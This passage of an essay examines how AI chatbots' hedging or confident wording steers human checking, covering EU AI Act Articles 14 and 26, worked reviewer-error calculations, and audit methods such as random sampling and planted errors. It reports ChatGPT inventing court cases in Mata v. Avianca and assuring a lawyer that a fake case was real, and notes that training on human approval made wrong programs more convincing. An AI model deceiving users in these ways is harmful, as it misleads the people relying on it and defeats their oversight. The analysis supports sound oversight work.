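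In the medical search experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's intention to use the assistant, so a company whose assistant hedges honestly could lose customers to one whose assistant does not. The best reply available is that impersonal hedges did not put people off. Wording such as "sources disagree about Monday" attributes the uncertainty to the evidence instead of the chatbot, but it is honest only when the sources do disagree.

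### When good signals replace checks

The most serious objection applies even if the training succeeds. People who learn that a chatbot's confident answers are usually right will stop checking them, and so will miss any that are wrong. Similarly, people searched less when Villavicencio and colleagues showed them step-by-step uncertainty scores.

Less checking does no harm in itself if confident answers are as reliable as they sound, but a model's stated confidence can be accurate on some kinds of questions and not on others. Models trained with RLCR, for example, were far better calibrated on questions like those in their training than on others. A person could use such a model for months on questions like those, learn correctly that "95% sure" answers are right about 95% of the time, and then ask a different kind of question, for which that is no longer true. The wording of the answer would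 not show the difference, and the user would be less prepared to check it than someone who had learned caution from a chatbot's frequent errors.

This is an argument for testing wording on the questions people actually ask, and for keeping some checks that do not depend on wording. A hospital, for example, could check a random sample of confident answers each week and compare their error rate with the rate the wording implies. The same point is a weaker argument for leaving models as they are, because a chatbot that states everything plainly also discourages checking, however poor the answer is.

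### What developers ask of their models in writing

The largest developers already list among their aims that models should express only as much confidence as the evidence supports. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character the company wants its chatbot to have and says that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process". Its account of honesty, as quoted in the essay *Model Integrity and Character*, calls for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning".

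OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" among the rules in the second version. It is a guideline, the Spec's weakest kind of rule, which the context of a conversation can override, while "Do not lie" is a higher-level rule.

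"Calibrated uncertainty" and "expressing uncertainty" mean different things. A model's uncertainty is calibrated if its confidence fits the evidence, even if it conveys none of that uncertainty to the reader. Expressing uncertainty is a matter of wording, so a model could do it by hedging every answer. A reader deciding whether to check an answer needs a model whose confidence fits the evidence and whose wording conveys that confidence.

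Models also fall short of their developers' written aims. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the Spec as "a north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems, and present a set of tests to measure how closely its models follow it. Such tests can show whether a model hedges where it should under the Spec. To find out whether the hedge helps users, a company would also have to count how many of them go on to open the museum's website.

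## Human sign-off as a safeguard: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, makes human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty rather than an aim that developers can change whenever they like. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score people for credit. Article 14 covers the people who supervise these systems, so it does not apply to a chatbot that gives museum opening hours.

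A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a person make the final decision. Draft European Commission guidelines, which the law firm Arthur Cox has summarised, treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them differently.

### What overseers must be able to do

Under the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must reach its users in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

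- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop.

An overseer could have all of these abilities and still approve a thousand outputs without checking any. Article 14 requires actual verification only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

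Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, making people aware of an AI's overconfidence did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### When the duties start

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay in July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

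Systems already in use before those dates are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old hiring system for years without Article 14 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The same amendment softened a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.

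### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name to it, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells an employer a tool for ranking job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The provider must design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must report this and suspend use.

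The automation bias clause applies to the provider, but the employer chooses the reviewers, sets how many applications they handle in an hour, and decides how managers treat someone who keeps overruling the software. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with 40 seconds per application can know about automation bias and still have no time to open the CV. Article 26 partly answers this objection, since an overseer with no time arguably lacks the "necessary support", but it sets no minimum review time.

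### Does anything govern wording?

None of these provisions covers hedging, tone or how sure an output should sound. The closest is Article 13, reproduced in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, which requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its requirement for "concise, complete, correct and clear" information applies to the instructions for use, not to the outputs. A provider could state in those instructions that its system is wrong 5% of the time and still have the system word every output without qualification.

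A regulator might reasonably argue under Article 14 that nobody can effectively oversee a system whose wrong outputs look exactly like its right ones. No court will test that reading until the article's duties apply.

Technical standards may settle more than the Act does. The German standards body published a draft European standard on human oversight for comment in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft's contents, which include sections on testing for automation bias, reviewing decisions afterwards and keeping reviewers independent. It is not yet clear how strict such tests will be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment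 to find out whether reviewers notice errors.

### How wording can misdirect a reviewer

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. It hedges 150 of the 1,000 and words the other 850 confidently. A reviewer has time for 290 checks and lets the wording guide them, checking 80% of the hedged outputs (120) and 20% of the confident ones (170). The reviewer finds 90% of the errors in the outputs they check. If h of the 50 errors are in hedged outputs, the number caught is

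0.9 × [0.8 × h + 0.2 × (50 − h)] = 9 + 0.54 × h.

| How the reviewer chooses 290 outputs | Errors in hedged outputs | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| By wording | 40 | about 31 |
| By wording | 10 | about 14 |
| By wording | 0 | 9 |
| At random | any number | about 13 |

With the same effort, the same reviewer catches 31 errors or nine, depending on which outputs the system hedges. In the third case, the reviewer would do better by ignoring the wording and choosing outputs at random. The break-even point is 7.5 hedged errors, or 15% of all errors, which matches the share of all outputs that are hedged. Using hedges to choose what to check therefore beats random checking only if the system hedges its wrong outputs more often than its outputs in general.

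Current models seem to pass this test narrowly. The open models that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would make about 270 checks, catching about 16 errors and missing the other 34. The same number of random checks would catch about 12.

The 80% and 20% figures are invented, and real reviewers may pay much less attention to hedges. In the medical search experiment, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. If a reviewer divided 290 checks in that proportion, they would catch about 17 errors if 40 of the errors were in hedged answers, and about 12 if none were. Misleading wording would then do less harm, but accurate wording would also help less.

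### Hedges that disappear on the way

Reviewers can't take a hedge into account if it was removed before the text reached them. Organisations increasingly pass text through several models before a person reads it, with one model extracting the facts and another summarising them. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied what happens to information along such a chain in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave a model a text, told it to share the important parts with the next AI, and repeated this 100 times, passing on only the latest version each time.

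One of the texts was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers marked 26 details, including names, sums of money, quotations and two hedged statements, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase". On average, 8.8 of the 26 survived. Most were lost in the first 20 retellings. Names and places tended to last, while hedges and supporting evidence disappeared quickly. Asking the model to write the final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

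People who read retold texts rated them as more credible and more polished than readers of the originals did, but remembered the facts less well. This doesn't show that losing the hedges made the texts more believable, because they had also lost quotations and sources and become smoother. The model was also told to share "the important parts", which encouraged cuts, and few real systems retell anything 100 times.

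Across the experiments, texts that began with different levels of certainty drifted towards the same moderate confidence, so a tentative report would end up sounding firmer and an overconfident one milder. For a reviewer, this loss of contrast matters more than the average level of confidence, because when all outputs sound alike the reviewer can't tell from the wording which to check. In the example with 40 hedged errors, removing the hedges would reduce the number of errors the reviewer catches from 31 to about 13, assuming they still made 290 checks. An organisation could avoid this by storing the first model's output and showing it to the reviewer next to the summary.

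### Signatures without checks

Lawyers had to sign for their work long before AI. By signing a document filed in a US federal court, a lawyer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. This safeguard failed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. According to Judge Kevin Castel's opinion, LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up the cases.

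Schwartz searched for one of the decisions, failed to find it and cited it anyway, because he did not believe that ChatGPT could make up a case. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find the decisions either. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Having more lawyers sign off did not prevent citation errors in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, described the events in an order of May 2025. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who did not know AI had been used and worked the outline into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the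 cases did not exist. When Wilner asked about those two, the lawyers sent a corrected brief that still contained invented material. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

Wilner wrote that the cited authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more, although one might expect convincing citations to discourage checking. Neither record identifies the AI's tone as a cause. Schwartz misunderstood what ChatGPT was, and the second firm in *Lacey* trusted its colleagues.

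Software can require people to approve each stage of a task, but it can't ensure that they read what they approve. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts reviews of scientific literature and pauses at set points until a researcher makes a decision. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey recorded what people said they would do, so some of those 22 might check if their own names were on the paper, and the other 41 might check less than they expected to.

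### Do trained professionals resist tone better?

Article 26 rests on the idea that competent, trained people make good overseers. Many would add, with some reason, that professionals are harder to sway with confident wording than the online volunteers in most experiments. Players of the capital cities game had only the wording to go on, whereas a doctor who reads a confident but absurd dosage can see that it is wrong. Professionals also have routines, such as looking up a cited case, that don't depend on how an answer sounds. And Palmeira and Heath found that people who tend to question their first intuition often took high confidence as a sign of incompetence, although they did not test professional training.

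The evidence on the other side is more direct, but little of it concerns tone. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a system that was not designed to be fair as one that was. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors who had come to trust an assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses. Programming students who could run their own tests still missed more errors after training on human approval made a model's programs more convincing. Schwartz had practised law for about 30 years when he relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented.

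Whether professionals check an answer also varies from one task to the next. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work and identified seven factors, often acting together, that affected whether they verified an answer. None of those who used Google's Gemini used its built-in button for double-checking a reply. Many of the 16 had worked on their topic for a year or less, so they were experts in research but not yet in the subject they were asking about.

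No experiment described here gave professionals and lay people the same answers in different tones and recorded who checked them. The most likely explanation is that expertise helps people recognise an error once they look closely, but has less effect on which outputs they choose to check. In the review example, if none of the 50 errors are hedged, an expert who recognises every error they check but still chooses what to check by wording would catch ten instead of nine. An ordinary reviewer who chose at random would catch 13.

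### Fixing in advance what gets checked

An organisation can avoid this problem by deciding, before anyone reads the outputs, which ones to review. Suppose a health service lets an AI prescribe acne medication without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews the decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a sample each week.

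The number of patients determines what the physician sees, so the AI's confident wording can't reduce the number of cases reviewed. It could still influence the physician's verdict on each case. The early stages also provide only limited evidence. If a physician who misses nothing finds no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. After 500 prescriptions with no serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but not for insulin.

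Random audits apply the same principle to systems already in use. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a 10% sample of decision logs as an example. In the review example, that would be 100 outputs containing about five errors, so an audit would catch few errors directly.

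The sample shows whether the hedges can be trusted. About 85 of the 100 sampled outputs would be confident. If all 50 errors were in confident outputs, the auditor would expect to find four or five in the sample and would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only ten of them were, the auditor would expect to find at most one. The reviewer's ordinary checks can't reliably provide this comparison, because a reviewer who picks outputs that look suspicious is not taking a fair sample.

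Planting errors in a system's output tests the reviewer rather than the system. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to Article 14. In its example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider would build this mode, and the deployer would use it for testing and training.

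AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, since a missed one could hurt someone in real use. The EDPS recommends introducing them regularly, provided that they don't affect individuals or disrupt the reviewers' work. AESIA's approach is safer, but reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. A hospital could get some of the benefits of both approaches by mixing invented patients into a real queue and blocking any action on them.

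A manager who plants errors should also vary how confidently they are worded. If 50 were hedged and 50 were confident, a reviewer with the habits in the example would catch about 36 of the hedged errors and nine of the confident ones. The difference would show how much wording affected the reviewer's checking, which a single detection rate would not show.

The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. This can greatly reduce missed errors where both people must examine every case, as in the biometric rule. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%, but their mistakes won't be unrelated if the second reviewer sees that the first has already approved.

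A second reviewer helps most when someone else chooses which outputs they check, and less when both reviewers choose for themselves and the same wording sways them both. If none of the errors are hedged, two such reviewers working separately would make 580 checks between them and catch about 16 of the 50 errors. Checking 580 randomly chosen outputs once each would catch 26.

A reviewer can also choose what to check by how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 outputs concern decisions where an error does 20 times the usual harm, and that errors are spread evenly, so this group contains five of the 50 errors. The reviewer could check all 100 and use the other 190 checks at random. The reviewer would still catch about 13 errors, but these would include four or five of the five serious ones, compared with one or two under purely random checking. The checks would prevent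 about 2.6 times as much harm as random checking.

A limited number of checks seems best used on high-stakes cases, because managers can often judge the stakes before they see the AI's output. They will sometimes judge wrongly, since a routine request can come from a patient with an unusual risk, so some random checks should remain. Making people pause to think before every decision, whatever the stakes, uses up time that could go to the cases where mistakes would do the most harm.

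The EDPS also recommends showing confidence scores with a system's outputs. This needs more care than the other measures, because scores that poorly distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones would misdirect human checking as badly as misplaced hedges do.

However the 290 checks are allocated, they do not make up for an unreliable system. Random checking catches 13 of the 50 errors, while halving the system's error rate would prevent 25 before any review. The EDPS therefore advises that a system needing frequent human correction should not be used until its developers have fixed it.
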